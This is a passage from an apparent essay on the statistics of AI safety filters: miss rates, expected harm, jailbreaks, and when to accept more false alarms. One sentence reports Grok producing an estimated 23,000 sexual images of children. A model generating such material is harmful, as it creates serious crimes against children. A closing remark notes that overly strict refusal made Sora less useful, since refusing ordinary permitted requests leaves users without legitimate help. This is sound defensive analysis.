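The filter that worked well for rude pictures would now more likely than not fail within a year. To reduce the yearly chance of failure to 1%, the operator would need a miss rate of 1 in 100,000, and even then the chance of failure over ten years would be almost 10%. Demonstrating that miss rate would take about 300,000 independent attempts without a miss.

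Strictly speaking, the right measure is expected harm, which is the expected number of misses multiplied by the harm each one does. When misses are very unlikely, this gives nearly the same answer as the chance of at least one miss, as the last two rows show. When misses are common, the two measures differ. The chance of at least one miss is then the better guide if the first miss does most of the damage, for example because the person who gets the instructions passes them on. If every miss does separate damage, the operator should use the expected number of misses.

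For sexual images of children, an operator has reason to track both the number of misses and the chance of any miss at all. A thousandfold cut in the estimated 23,000 such images that Grok produced would have spared many victims, but it would still have left about 23, each a serious crime.

A harmful answer also does not always lead to catastrophe, because someone with instructions for a weapon still needs materials, equipment and skill, and may be caught. If only one in 100 people who received the instructions could carry them out, the yearly chance of an attack in the first row would fall from 63% to about 1%. That is a strong reason not to treat every jailbreak as a disaster. But the one in 100 is a guess, and the true share may rise as models get better at helping with the practical steps.

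More false alarms are also worth accepting when the potential harm is more severe. Few people need detailed help with dangerous pathogens, so an operator can refuse many borderline questions on that subject and perhaps give verified researchers separate access. Applying the same strictness to every mention of a celebrity or a cartoon would make the product useless, as Sora's users complained.
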